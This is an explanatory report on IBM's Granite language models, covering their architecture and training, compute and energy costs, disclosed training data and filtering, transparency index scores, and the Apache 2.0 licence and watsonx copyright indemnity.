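# IBM's Granite Models, from Granite 1 to Granite 3

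## What are the Granite models, and how were they built?

Granite is a family of language models that IBM builds for business customers. The first appeared in September 2023 as a proprietary product on watsonx, IBM's commercial platform for building and running AI applications. Since May 2024, IBM has also let anyone download Granite models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The family now includes models for program code, images, speech and forecasting, but the language models remain its core.

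A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and "8B" in a model's name means that it has about 8 billion of them. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to slightly improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue text well but is poor at doing what a user asks. Further training on requests paired with answers turns it into an instruct model. Researchers call a model with such broad training a foundation model, because a company can adapt it to many tasks, from summarising contracts to sorting customer complaints.

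IBM has kept most of its models small on purpose. *Building AI for business*, IBM's launch post of September 2023, cites as an advantage that a 13-billion-parameter model fits on a single Nvidia V100 chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 26 gigabytes. A year later, IBM (2024) reported that in several early trials, small Granite models tuned on a company's own data had cost 3 to 23 times less than large frontier models. That range comes from comparing watsonx's prices per million tokens for open models with OpenAI's for GPT-4 models, so it reflects what a customer pays to run the models and apparently leaves out the cost of tuning.

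### Granite 1

The first release consisted of granite.13b.instruct and granite.13b.chat, two variants of one English-only base model. IBM Research's technical report *Granite Foundation Models* (revised May 2024) describes a standard transformer, which is a stack of similar layers that use an operation called attention to combine each token with information from the tokens before it. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and adds in their values, weighted by how closely the keys match. Several of these comparisons, called heads, run in parallel.

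While it writes an answer, the model has to hold the keys and values of everything it has read so far in memory, and with a separate set for each head that store grows large. IBM chose multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values, so that the model would be cheaper to run. It also used FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with less memory, and could therefore give the model a context of 8,192 tokens. (The context is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Many models of the time stopped at 2,048.)

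IBM trained version 1 on 256 Nvidia A100 chips for 1,056 hours, or 44 days. For version 2, it continued training the same base model on the same hardware for another 48 days, adding six new datasets, most of them financial.

*Granite Foundation Models* says in its introduction that version 1 was trained on 1 trillion tokens, but its section on training gives 1.25 trillion. That section bases its figure on 300,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, which comes to 1.2 trillion. Rounding may explain this smaller gap, since 512 sequences at the full length of 8,192 tokens make 4.19 million tokens per step, or 1.26 trillion over 300,000 steps. IBM made the first products from an early checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the base model, so the 1 trillion figure may be the number of tokens used up to that checkpoint, with training continuing afterward. Both figures lead to the same total of 2.5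 trillion for version 2, either by adding 1.5 trillion to the first or by doubling the second.

IBM trained the two variants differently after pre-training. For the instruct model, it used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers to example prompts. The examples for version 2 came from public collections such as Flan and Dolly, the AI company Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and IBM's own synthetic dialogues and summaries. IBM trained the later chat model, version 2.1, on synthetic data designed to improve conversation, safety and instruction-following. The chat model works best with a standing instruction that describes it as "a cautious assistant".

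### Granite Code

In May 2024 IBM released four models for programming, with 3, 8, 20 and 34 billion parameters. They were the first large Granite language models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the parameters. As Mishra, Stallone and colleagues explain in *Granite Code Models* (2024), pre-training had two phases. The first used only code, in 116 programming languages, with 4 trillion tokens for the 3B and 8B models and 3 trillion for the 20B. The second added 500 billion tokens, 80% code and 20% technical, mathematical and other natural-language text, to improve the models' reasoning.

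Next-token prediction teaches a model to write code from top to bottom, but programmers often need a piece in the middle of a file. The team therefore gave equal weight to a second objective, fill-in-the-middle, in which the model predicts missing code from the code before and after it.

The team built the 34B from the 20B. After training the 20B on 1.6 trillion tokens, they duplicated its 52 layers, removed the last 8 from the original and the first 8 from the copy, and joined the remaining 44 from each into a single model of 88 layers. Mishra and colleagues saw only a small drop in performance, even though layer 45 of the new model now received input from a layer it had never followed in training, and further training soon made up the loss. The 34B was trained on 1.4 trillion more tokens of code and then went through the common second phase. Since IBM was training the 20B anyway, the 34B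 needed 1.9 trillion tokens of training of its own instead of 3.5 trillion.

The next general-purpose release was Granite 3.0, and IBM seems never to have used the name "Granite 2" for a family of models. IBM announced Granite 3.0 as its "third-generation" flagship without identifying a second generation. The most likely candidate is granite.13b.v2, the continued version of the first base model.

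### Granite 3.0

IBM released Granite 3.0 on 21 October 2024, again under Apache 2.0, alongside Granite Guardian, a separate set of models that check prompts and answers for harm. Granite 3.0 has four language models, each with a base and an instruct version. Two are dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a selected part of their parameters for each token. The figures below come from the technical report, the Granite Team's *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024). One GPU-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for one hour.

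| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, dense | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 192,030 | 174.6 |
| 8B, dense | 8.1 billion | 8.1 billion | 12 trillion | 832,102 | 757.0 |
| 1B, mixture of experts | 1.3 billion | 400 million | 10 trillion | 71,171 | 64.5 |
| 3B, mixture of experts | 3.3 billion | 800 million | 10 trillion | 133,308 | 121.2 |

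IBM deliberately designed the dense models to closely resemble Meta's Llama so that existing open-source software could run and fine-tune them. The models use grouped-query attention, a compromise between sharing one set of keys and values across all attention heads and giving each head its own. In the 8B model, 32 heads share 8 sets.

In a mixture-of-experts model, attention works as before, but the block that follows it in each layer gives way to a collection of small networks, the experts, with a router in front of them. For a token with the internal representation *x*, the router computes one score per expert by multiplying *x* with a matrix of learned numbers. It keeps the *k* highest scores and converts them into weights *g* that add up to 1. The output is then the weighted sum

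*y* = Σ *g*ₑ · *f*ₑ(*x*),

where *f*ₑ is expert number *e*. An expert outside the top *k* has weight zero, so the computer never has to run it. In Granite 3.0 *k* is 8, out of 32 experts in the 1B and 40 in the 3B.

Without a correction, a router tends to favour a few experts and underuse the rest. IBM therefore added a penalty to the training objective. It multiplies the share of tokens each expert receives by the share of probability the router gives that expert, then sums the results across experts. This penalty grows when tokens are concentrated on the same experts. A second penalty discourages extreme router scores, which make training unstable. Some earlier designs capped the number of tokens per expert and dropped the surplus. The Granite Team avoided this because earlier research had found that dropping tokens harms training.

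Routing saved computing time in training, but less than the parameter counts would suggest. The 3B mixture has a third as many active parameters as the dense 2B, yet it took only 17% fewer GPU-hours per trillion tokens (about 13,300 compared with about 16,000). The stronger argument for these models is their use after training, on ordinary processors or where an answer has to come quickly.

### Training in stages

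Pre-training again had two stages. The first used large amounts of medium-quality text to build general knowledge, with 10 trillion tokens for the dense models and 8 trillion for the mixture-of-experts models. The second used 2 trillion tokens and mixed in better material. Web text fell from 69.5% to 45% of the data, mathematics rose from 1.5% to 10%, and instruction examples made up another 10%.

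The Granite Team found these proportions by experiment. For the first stage, it trained thousands of tiny models, of 10 million parameters each, on randomly chosen mixtures. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others whatever the mixture, so the team also trained a small reference model on each kind alone and subtracted its error from the tiny models' error on the same text. It then chose the mixture with the lowest average difference. Earlier work had recommended minimising the largest difference instead, but the team found that this favoured a few kinds of text on which the models could improve little, at the expense of the rest.

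Tiny models cannot do the tasks that the second stage was meant to improve, so the team had to run that stage's experiments on the 2B model itself. It ran a few hundred trials of 30 billion tokens each and fitted a linear regression to predict accuracy from the data mixture.

The team also saved compute when choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. They searched for good settings on models of 36 million parameters and used scaling rules to adapt them to the full-sized models. Granite 1 lowered the learning rate along a curve towards an end point fixed in advance. In Granite 3.0, the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens seen, after a short warm-up, and drops quickly only at the end. This lets engineers stop training early or add data without having planned for it.

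Post-training, the work that turns a base model into an instruct model, began with supervised fine-tuning on 20 million samples, then on 100,000 more with an emphasis on high-quality reasoning over several turns of conversation. Reinforcement learning followed. Here the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual form, which IBM adopted, the quantity to maximise for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

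*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)],

where *r* is the reward, π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(*y*|*x*) the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to it before. The second term is a charge for drifting away from that starting point, and β sets its price. Without it a model can learn odd answers that happen to please the scorer.

IBM applied three methods in turn. It first had the model write 64 answers to each prompt and trained it on the best-ranked ones. It then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for this objective, followed by a short run of BRAIn, a method that pursues the same objective with different mathematics. (The text of *Granite 3.0 Language Models* gives this order, but a diagram caption in the paper gives the reverse.) The team rated Granite's answers by averaging three automatic scores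 and collected no human ratings of them. Two scores came from reward models built on models from the French company Mistral, and the third compared how probable an answer was under the 8B model and under the weaker 2B model. This is cheap, but human preferences reached Granite 3.0 only indirectly, through the data behind the scorers.

### What the 8B cost

IBM gave its fullest account of costs to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of 100 yes-or-no indicators of what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains the company's answers. The final training run of the 8B took 832,102 GPU-hours, at a measured 6.8×10¹⁷ operations per hour:

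832,102 × 6.8×10¹⁷ ≈ 5.66×10²³ operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For 8.1 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that gives 5.8×10²³ operations, within 3% of IBM's figure.

The reported duration is harder to reconcile with the GPU-hours. IBM reported using 768 chips over 120 days, which at continuous use would be 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than two and a half times the stated number. All 768 chips running without a break would have finished in 45 days. The 120 days must therefore include pauses, periods on fewer chips, or work that IBM did not count in the GPU-hours.

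IBM estimated that the 8B model cost about $10 million in total: $4 million for data processing, and $2 million each for the search for good training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training with its experiments. It priced GPU-hours at $2.25, an assumed market rate, so the final pre-training run's 832,102 hours come to $1.9 million. When work served several models, IBM assigned part of its cost to the 8B in proportion to that model's share of the final pre-training hours. The estimate covers only machine time, so salaries and fees for licensed data are presumably extra.

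The run that produced the model used a fifth of the total compute, and the pattern is the same across the whole family. According to Stanford CRFM, IBM used 7.7 million GPU-hours, or about 5.30×10²⁴ operations, to develop Granite 3.0. The four final runs used 1.23 million GPU-hours, or 16%, the same share that IBM assigned to pre-training in a separate breakdown. Experiments on the data mixture took 37%. An estimate of the compute needed to develop a model like this will be too low by a factor of about five or six if it counts only the final run.

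The energy figure of 757 megawatt-hours for the 8B is also an estimate. It multiplies GPU-hours by 700 watts per chip and adds 30% for the data centre's overhead. IBM converted this to 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide using the US grid average of 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, even though the cluster, Blue Vela, runs on renewable energy. For version 1 of granite.13b, IBM reported 22 tonnes, but used a local factor of 0.12. Much of the gap between the two models reflects a difference in energy use, since the older one used about 153 megawatt-hours, but the choice of factor accounts for a roughly threefold difference.

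### Later releases

IBM updated Granite 3 quickly. On 18 December 2024, it released Granite 3.1, which extended the context of all the language models to 128,000 tokens. *IBM Granite 3.1* (Soule and Bergmann, 2024) equates this to about a 300-page book. IBM had trained the 3.0 models on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Version 3.1 also added small embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a search system can compare meanings. Granite 3.2, released on 25 February 2025, added a vision model for reading documents and an experimental reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. In this mode, the model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Granite 3.3 then added speech.

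Granite 4.0, released later in 2025, introduced hybrid models that replace most attention layers with a design called Mamba-2. Mamba-2 carries a fixed-size summary through the text instead of storing keys and values for every token, and IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* puts the reduction in memory at over 70%. In April 2026, Granite 4.1 updated the language, vision, speech, embedding and Guardian models together. Granite 4.2 followed on 25 August 2026 with dense models of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* attributes their skill at multi-step tasks largely to several added rounds of reinforcement learning. They were still the newest Granite language models at the start of December 2026. IBM has so far used the number 5.0 only for specialised models: two for speech recognition, released with 4.2, and Granite Vision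 5.0, a 4B model that extracts data from charts, tables and forms. Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026) reports the release of a compressed version of Granite Vision 5.0 on 2 December and notes that the model's language component started out as the 3B model of Granite 4.1.

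## What training data does IBM disclose, and what does it keep back?

IBM names the datasets it trains Granite on, which few large developers do, but it does not publish the finished corpus. Outsiders can see where the text came from and how IBM filtered it, but they cannot check whether a particular book or article is in it.

### The sources of Granite 1

In *Granite Foundation Models*, IBM lists 14 sources for version 1 of granite.13b and describes each in a line or two. They include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as scientific papers, court opinions, patents and company filings going back to 1934. The list does not show how much text came from each source.

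Many developers at the time used ready-made collections such as The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, or C4, Google's cleaned extract of Common Crawl. IBM said it built its own because the existing collections had too little text on subjects that matter to businesses, and because critics had found toxic and pirated material in them. Even so, most of IBM's sources have a counterpart among the 22 components that EleutherAI listed for The Pile in 2020.

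| | Sources |
|---|---|
| In both | arXiv, Common Crawl, DeepMind Mathematics, Free Law, GitHub, Hacker News, OpenWebText, Project Gutenberg, PubMed Central, Stack Exchange, US patents, Wikipedia |
| Only in Granite version 1 | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings, Webhose |
| Only in The Pile | Books3, BookCorpus2, film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, Enron emails, European Parliament proceedings, philosophy papers, health-research grant abstracts, PubMed abstracts, Ubuntu chat logs |

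The files behind these names are not identical. IBM's patents run to May 2023, for example, and it used eight English Wikimedia projects, while The Pile has only Wikipedia. But the main differences are that IBM added financial filings and a commercial web feed, and left out some of the material most likely to cause legal trouble, including Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Books3 later featured in copyright lawsuits against several AI developers.

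For version 2, IBM added earnings-call transcripts, company annual reports, data from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, finance textbooks, financial research papers and its own product documentation. The annual reports probably overlap with the SEC filings already in version 1. IBM removed duplicates only within each dataset, so the model may have seen some reports twice.

### From web page to training text

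Before IBM adds a dataset, someone has to submit it for clearance. The request covers the dataset's contents, owner, intended use, licence, usage restrictions and any personal information, and reviewers assess it on technical, business and governance grounds. Applicants have to supply licensing information only "if available", so an unknown licence apparently does not rule a dataset out. Reviewers also judge each dataset as a whole, and with a source like Common Crawl they can hardly check the rights to each of its billions of pages.

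A page from an approved dataset then goes through a series of automatic steps. Software extracts the text, strips out images and HTML tags, and looks for duplicates, since repeated text can teach a model artificial patterns. To find exact copies, it computes a hash, a short code derived from the text, and keeps one document per code. Near-copies, such as the same press release on two sites, call for a measure of similarity:

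J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of features, usually short runs of words, in two documents. J, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

Comparing every pair would take far too long, since a billion documents make about 5×10¹⁷ pairs. IBM used a shortcut called MinHash for Granite 3.0, as *Granite 3.0 Language Models* describes. A hash function turns every feature into a number, and the software keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short fingerprint. The software then groups documents whose fingerprints partly match and calculates J only for pairs within the same group.

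IBM next identifies each document's language, and for Granite 1 it dropped everything that was not English. The software then splits the document into sentences, and the HAP filter, IBM's classifier for hate, abuse and profanity, scores each one. IBM chose a cut-off by studying the distribution of these scores, and it removes any document that exceeds the cut-off. IBM does not give the cut-off in its accounts of this step for Granite 1 and Granite 3, so a reader cannot tell how much abuse a document may contain and still be included.

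The rules for quality are far more specific. IBM adapted them from those for Gopher, a DeepMind language model:

| Measure | Sign of low quality |
|---|---|
| Length | Under 50 or over 100,000 words |
| Average word length | Under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Symbols relative to words | Over 10% |
| Lines with bullet points | Over 90% |
| Lines with an ellipsis | Over 30% |
| Words containing letters | Under 80% |
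| Common words (the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with) | Fewer than two of the eight |

IBM also scored each document with KenLM, a simple statistical language model trained on Wikipedia. The score is the perplexity, P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), where P is the probability the model assigns the document's *n* words in sequence. Predictable text has a low perplexity, so this check favours writing that resembles an encyclopaedia.

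The last check compares the page's address with a blocklist of sites known for pirated or counterfeit material, including those in a 2022 review of notorious piracy markets. It doesn't exclude ordinary news articles on their publishers' own sites, though these are usually under copyright too. IBM then drops the documents that failed, converts the rest into tokens and logs each step, so that it can trace a model back to the exact version of each dataset.

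According to *Granite Foundation Models*, this process cut the corpus by 68%, from 6.48 to 2.07 terabytes. In its launch post, IBM gave the sizes as 7 and 2.4 terabytes. Units may explain most of the difference. If the paper's figures are in binary terabytes (2⁴⁰ bytes), they convert to 7.1 and 2.3 ordinary terabytes. Either way, the final corpus is small for 1 trillion tokens, which would take up about 4 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token of English text. IBM presumably measured compressed files or trained the model on some of the text more than once.

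### What changed by Granite 3

By Granite 3, IBM relied heavily on web collections that others had assembled. It told Stanford CRFM that its five largest public sources by volume were FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, its own crawls, and the code collections StarCoderdata and GitHub Clean. FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, and DCLM, from a research consortium, are both filtered extracts of Common Crawl. For its own crawls, IBM uses software that checks each site's robots.txt, a file in which owners can tell crawlers to stay away.

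IBM also licenses data from four suppliers: OntoChem, which specialises in scientific text; Webhose, which sells feeds of web content; IEEE, the engineering association and publisher; and Scale, a data-labelling company. It pays OntoChem, IEEE and Scale a licence fee, but its contract with Webhose bars it from disclosing what it pays.

Synthetic data is the other large addition, mainly for training the models to follow instructions. IBM generated it with two Mixtral models from Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and two of its own Granite code models. In one method, Evol-Instruct, a model rewrites an existing instruction to make it more complex, over five rounds with simple quality checks. In another, MagPie, the model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, makes up a request and then answers it. IBM aimed for 5 to 10 million such samples from each model before filtering. For code,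 the 34B Granite model produced 235,000 examples in six programming languages.

IBM generated its synthetic data using only openly available models with non-restrictive licences. The licence for one of these, Mixtral, lets IBM use the model's output, but Mistral has not published the model's training data. IBM can therefore trace a synthetic example to Mixtral, but not to the data Mixtral learned from.

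The pipeline changed less than the sources. It now keeps text in 12 languages and, according to IBM, code in 116 programming languages. IBM looks up each code repository's licence through GitHub and keeps only permissively licensed files. It also scans for malware and removes code files that are mostly markup or data.

IBM told Stanford CRFM that about 80% of its non-code documents were in English, with no other language above 2.3%, and that finance and business made up 40% of all documents. These percentages describe the documents IBM had before it chose its training mixture, not the data it trained the models on.

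IBM's *Granite 3.0 8B Base*, the model card for the largest base model, describes the training data as a mix of open-source and proprietary material. The technical report names the individual datasets in an appendix of about nine pages and links to the public ones. Datasets marked as curated by IBM that have no link are not public. IBM says it holds back the corpus to respect licensing restrictions.

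IBM partly makes up for this by publishing its method for filtering web text. It built GneissWeb, a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens, by filtering Common Crawl. IBM donated the recipe to the Linux Foundation, and Common Crawl has released the accompanying annotations. Someone with enough computing power can therefore rebuild GneissWeb, but not IBM's own crawls or the licensed material.

IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that IBM gathered 10 petabytes of data and that the models use only a tiny part of it. It also states that researchers "avoided copyrighted content", which cannot be literally true. IBM needs a licence for IEEE's publications because they are under copyright, and most ordinary web pages are too. FineWeb's open licence covers the collection, but whoever wrote each page keeps the rights to it. The statement is more plausible if it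 refers to pirated content, which IBM tries to exclude.

### How the transparency index scores

The best-known outside assessment of these disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies, including IBM, submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

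The index measures what a company discloses, not whether its practices are good. A company can earn a point by stating that it does not do something.

IBM first took part in May 2024 and scored 64, six points above the average. That edition had 14 developers, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average had risen by 21 points since 2023. IBM received points for naming its 20 sources and describing its filters, but the scorers refused it four others on data. Their reasons are in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024):

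- **Data creators:** IBM argued that for 19 of the 20 sources the name implied who the authors were, such as judges or inventors. The scorers wanted information about the people themselves.
- **Copyright status:** IBM pointed to its filtering, but the scorers could not tell which data was under copyright.
- **Licence status:** The list of sources did not make clear which data was under licence.
- **Personal information:** IBM cited its clearance process, which looks for personal information, but had not disclosed whether the data contained any.

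The scoring was sometimes lenient. IBM got a point for disclosing steps to limit copyrighted material, although the only example the scorers cited was that the US copyright on the Project Gutenberg books had expired.

In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave IBM 95 out of 100 for Granite 3.3. The average was 40.69, and the runner-up, the AI company Writer, scored 72. IBM's score was the highest in the index's three editions, 10 points above the best of 2024. But the 2025 and 2024 scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and reworked another 36. After these changes, IBM no longer had to answer four questions it had failed, about the training data's copyright status, its licence status, its original creators and whether it contains personal information.

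The rise was still real. The researchers made several other indicators stricter, and seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions lost points. IBM also disclosed much new information, and it was the only company in the index to name its licensed sources.

### What the 95 covers

IBM earned all 20 points on training data in the 2025 index, but some of them require less than their names suggest. The point for data "replicability", for example, requires a company to link to its public datasets and name the suppliers of third-party data, but not to disclose anything about datasets it developed itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by the index's team, credits IBM as the only company with enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data, though they could replicate only the parts available to them. The dataset list that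 earned IBM the point is the one for Granite 3.0, so it cannot cover anything IBM added for 3.3.

Another point in the index is for giving an outside party direct access to the data. IBM named Red Hat, which is its subsidiary, and Schellman, an auditing firm. Schellman had access while assessing IBM for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. IBM is the only company in the index that gave such access. But this kind of audit examines processes and controls, so the certificate does not establish that IBM had the rights to every document.

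Three more points depend on IBM's answer that it acquired no new human-generated data, which made the follow-up questions about instructions and working conditions inapplicable. However, IBM lists "very small amounts of human-curated data" among the sources for instruction training in its Granite 3.0 model card. Both statements may be true if staff selected existing examples and did not write new ones. IBM Research also describes working with the companies DataForce and Defined.ai to collect human-made examples, some of which went into add-ons for the models, but it doesn't give dates.

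The five points that IBM missed were:

1. **Train-test overlap:** how much of the benchmark material also appears in the training data.
2. **Reproducible tests of safety training:** the code and prompts to check how much it reduces harmful answers.
3. **Geographic statistics:** where people use the models.
4. **Enterprise users:** which companies use them most.
5. **Enforcement statistics:** how often IBM acts on violations of its usage policy.

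No company earned either of the first two. The missing overlap figure matters most for judging Granite, because a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory. IBM said it had not measured the overlap for Granite 3 but planned to for Granite 4.

IBM earned five points on use of the models, largely by stating that it had no data. It said that its terms give it no access to customers' usage data on watsonx, and that it has no figures for outside products built on Granite or for users of its own products. Some indicators had required information that only another party held, so after talking to companies, Wan and colleagues added a rule that lets a developer earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the information and who has it. This seems fair for a model that anyone can download and run privately, but it means that IBM's score of 95 includes points for saying it did not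 have the information.

A company's score also depends on the effort it puts into its report. The researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and observed that almost all of IBM's answers followed the sample format. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers had to compile, partly because companies could include information that was not yet public.

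IBM gives a partly commercial explanation for its score. Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, told IBM Research that openness about how IBM makes its models had always been part of its pitch to customers. Wan and colleagues offer a similar account. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have reason to ask about its data. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have reason to disclose little.

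The EU AI Act may narrow that difference, because it requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training data. The rules took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. IBM has signed the accompanying code of practice, but companies that have not signed must also publish a summary.

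## What do the open licence and the copyright indemnity give a user?

A company that downloads a Granite model's parameters from Hugging Face and runs them on its own machines may do almost anything with the model, but it has to defend itself if a copyright owner sues. A company that pays IBM per token to use the same model through watsonx has to follow IBM's rules, and in return IBM gives it an indemnity, a contractual promise to bear the cost of certain legal claims by third parties. According to IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai*, the promise covers only IBM models that a customer accesses from watsonx.ai, the part of the platform that runs models, so it doesn't extend to identical parameters from Hugging Face.

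### What Apache 2.0 permits

Apache 2.0 lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the model permanently and for free, including for commercial purposes. A company can fine-tune Granite, sell the result under a new name and keep its modified parameters secret. If it distributes the model, it has to include the licence, preserve the existing copyright notices and mark the files it changed.

The licence also contains a patent grant, which matters because IBM holds so many patents. IBM gives up the right to enforce its patents against people for using the model as released. The grant doesn't cover what a user builds around the model, so a search system attached to Granite could still infringe an IBM patent. A user who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for that model.

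The copyright and patent grants in Apache 2.0 cover only rights that IBM holds. IBM can't license a novelist's copyright, so the licence is no defence if Granite reproduces a passage from a novel. It provides the model "as is", with no warranty that the model doesn't infringe other people's rights, and excludes IBM's liability for damages as far as the law allows. A company that resells Granite may offer its own customers an indemnity, but it must then protect IBM from any liability that results from that offer.

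When IBM announced the code models in May 2024, it said its aim was to make coding easier for as many developers as possible. Mishra and colleagues gave a more commercial reason, arguing that companies were wary of existing open models because developers disclosed little about the training data and the licence terms could complicate commercial use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, had its own acceptable-use policy and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Corporate lawyers already knew Apache 2.0 from ordinary software. IBM probably also hoped that free models would bring customers to watsonx, where it charges for running them.

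### Is Granite open source?

IBM calls Granite open source. For ordinary software, the Apache licence and the source code would be enough to justify that description. But a user can modify a model's parameters without being able to see how the developer produced them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. That definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

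Open weights alone therefore do not meet the definition, but a developer can meet it without releasing all its training data. If it cannot share some of the data, it must describe where that data came from and how it selected and processed it. Some free-software advocates opposed this concession because nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The OSI defended it by saying that the law sometimes allows a developer to train on material, such as medical records, that it may not redistribute.

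Granite meets part of this standard. IBM earned the transparency index's point for data replicability, which Stanford CRFM says is based on two of the OSI's criteria. Those two cover only public and third-party data, while the OSI also requires a description of the data a developer keeps to itself. IBM has also published an open version of its pre-training code, but the index does not require released code to match what a company used internally, so the two may differ. Granite comes closer to the definition than most open-weight models, though IBM's disclosures do not establish that it qualifies. A downloader's legal rights come from Apache 2.0 whether or not it does.

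### What the indemnity covers

On 28 September 2023, IBM (2023) announced that its standard intellectual property protection for hardware and software would also cover the models it had developed for watsonx. IBM's *Generative AI that’s tailored for your business needs with watsonx.ai* adds that the company does not cap its liability under this indemnity or ask customers to indemnify it for their use of the models.

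The indemnity comes from the customer's general contract with IBM. IBM treats its own foundation models as part of the watsonx.ai service, so the contract's protection for IBM products extends to them. One current version is IBM's *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), written for British public bodies. If a third party claims that an IBM product infringes a patent or copyright, IBM will defend the customer and pay the court's final award or a settlement that IBM has approved. The customer has to notify IBM promptly in writing, supply the information it requests and let it control the defence. The indemnity does not cover claims over trademarks, trade secrets, privacy or defamation.

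The lack of a cap is worth a lot to a small customer. The British agreement limits IBM's liability for most claims to 125% of what the customer paid for the product, counting at most 12 months of recurring charges, but it exempts payments to third parties over infringement. On IBM's price list, the 8B instruct model of Granite 3 costs $0.212 per million tokens. A company that processes a billion tokens a month would pay $2,544 a year, so its limit would be $3,180, and a single copyright lawsuit could easily cost more.

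Whether customers must indemnify IBM in return depends on which contract they sign. They have no such obligation under the Client Relationship Agreement, according to *IBM CRA Certified Contract*, a summary by the contract reviewer TermScout. Under IBM's Cloud Services Agreement, they must indemnify IBM for claims based on their own content or arising from violations of law, according to TermScout's *IBM CSA Certified Contract*. IBM's 2023 statement still holds for customers who only use Granite, but not if documents they upload lead to a lawsuit.

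IBM's older documentation excluded any indemnity for other developers' models. IBM now offers a capped indemnity for some of them. For example, it covers Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to *Models*, an IBM page on the document-conversion tool Docling for IBM watsonx.

### Does it cover what the model writes?

A customer is more likely to get into legal trouble over text that Granite generates than over the model itself, but the 2023 announcement did not mention outputs. IBM has since extended the indemnity to the output of "covered models", which include the IBM-developed models available from watsonx.ai.

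The detailed conditions appear in the licence that IBM (2025) wrote for watsonx Orchestrate On-Prem, a related product for building AI agents. The terms for watsonx.ai may differ in detail. For Orchestrate, IBM covers patent and copyright claims over an output if the customer:

1. had a paid subscription when the model generated it;
2. had turned on all the filters and logging features that IBM recommends or supplies, and hands over the resulting records on request;
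3. was using a supported version of the model;
4. was using the model within its own enterprise and for its intended purpose;
5. takes reasonable steps that IBM requests to limit the damage, which may include no longer using the output;
6. had no reasonable basis to know that the output was infringing or likely to infringe.

The second condition is easy to miss because, in the model terms for watsonx.ai, IBM only recommends guardrails, filtering and logging. If the same condition applies to watsonx.ai, a customer who ignores that recommendation, perhaps to avoid storing confidential prompts, loses protection for the output.

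The fourth leaves some doubt about products for the public. An employee who drafts a brochure with Granite is using the model within the enterprise, even if outsiders later read the brochure. It is less clear whether a chatbot that lets a company's customers prompt Granite directly also counts as use within the enterprise, so a company planning one would want IBM's answer in writing.

The third affects anyone who prefers to stay with an old model. IBM regularly retires models from watsonx.ai, with at least 90 days' notice, and it already lists the 8B instruct model of Granite 3 as deprecated, the usual step before withdrawal. The British agreement also excludes claims that the customer could have avoided by using a current version. So if IBM released a new Granite without a disputed dataset, customers who kept using the old one might lose their cover. Anyone who downloads the open model can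 keep using it indefinitely, but without the indemnity.

### Fine-tuning and other software

IBM encourages customers to adapt Granite with their own data. The British agreement does not expressly exclude fine-tuned models from the indemnity, but it does exclude claims caused by the customer's content. In the Orchestrate licence, IBM counts prompts and fine-tuning data as customer content. If a publisher fine-tunes Granite inside IBM's platform on articles it had no right to use, the publisher has to bear any resulting claim itself. The indemnity should still apply if the infringing passage came from IBM's own training data.

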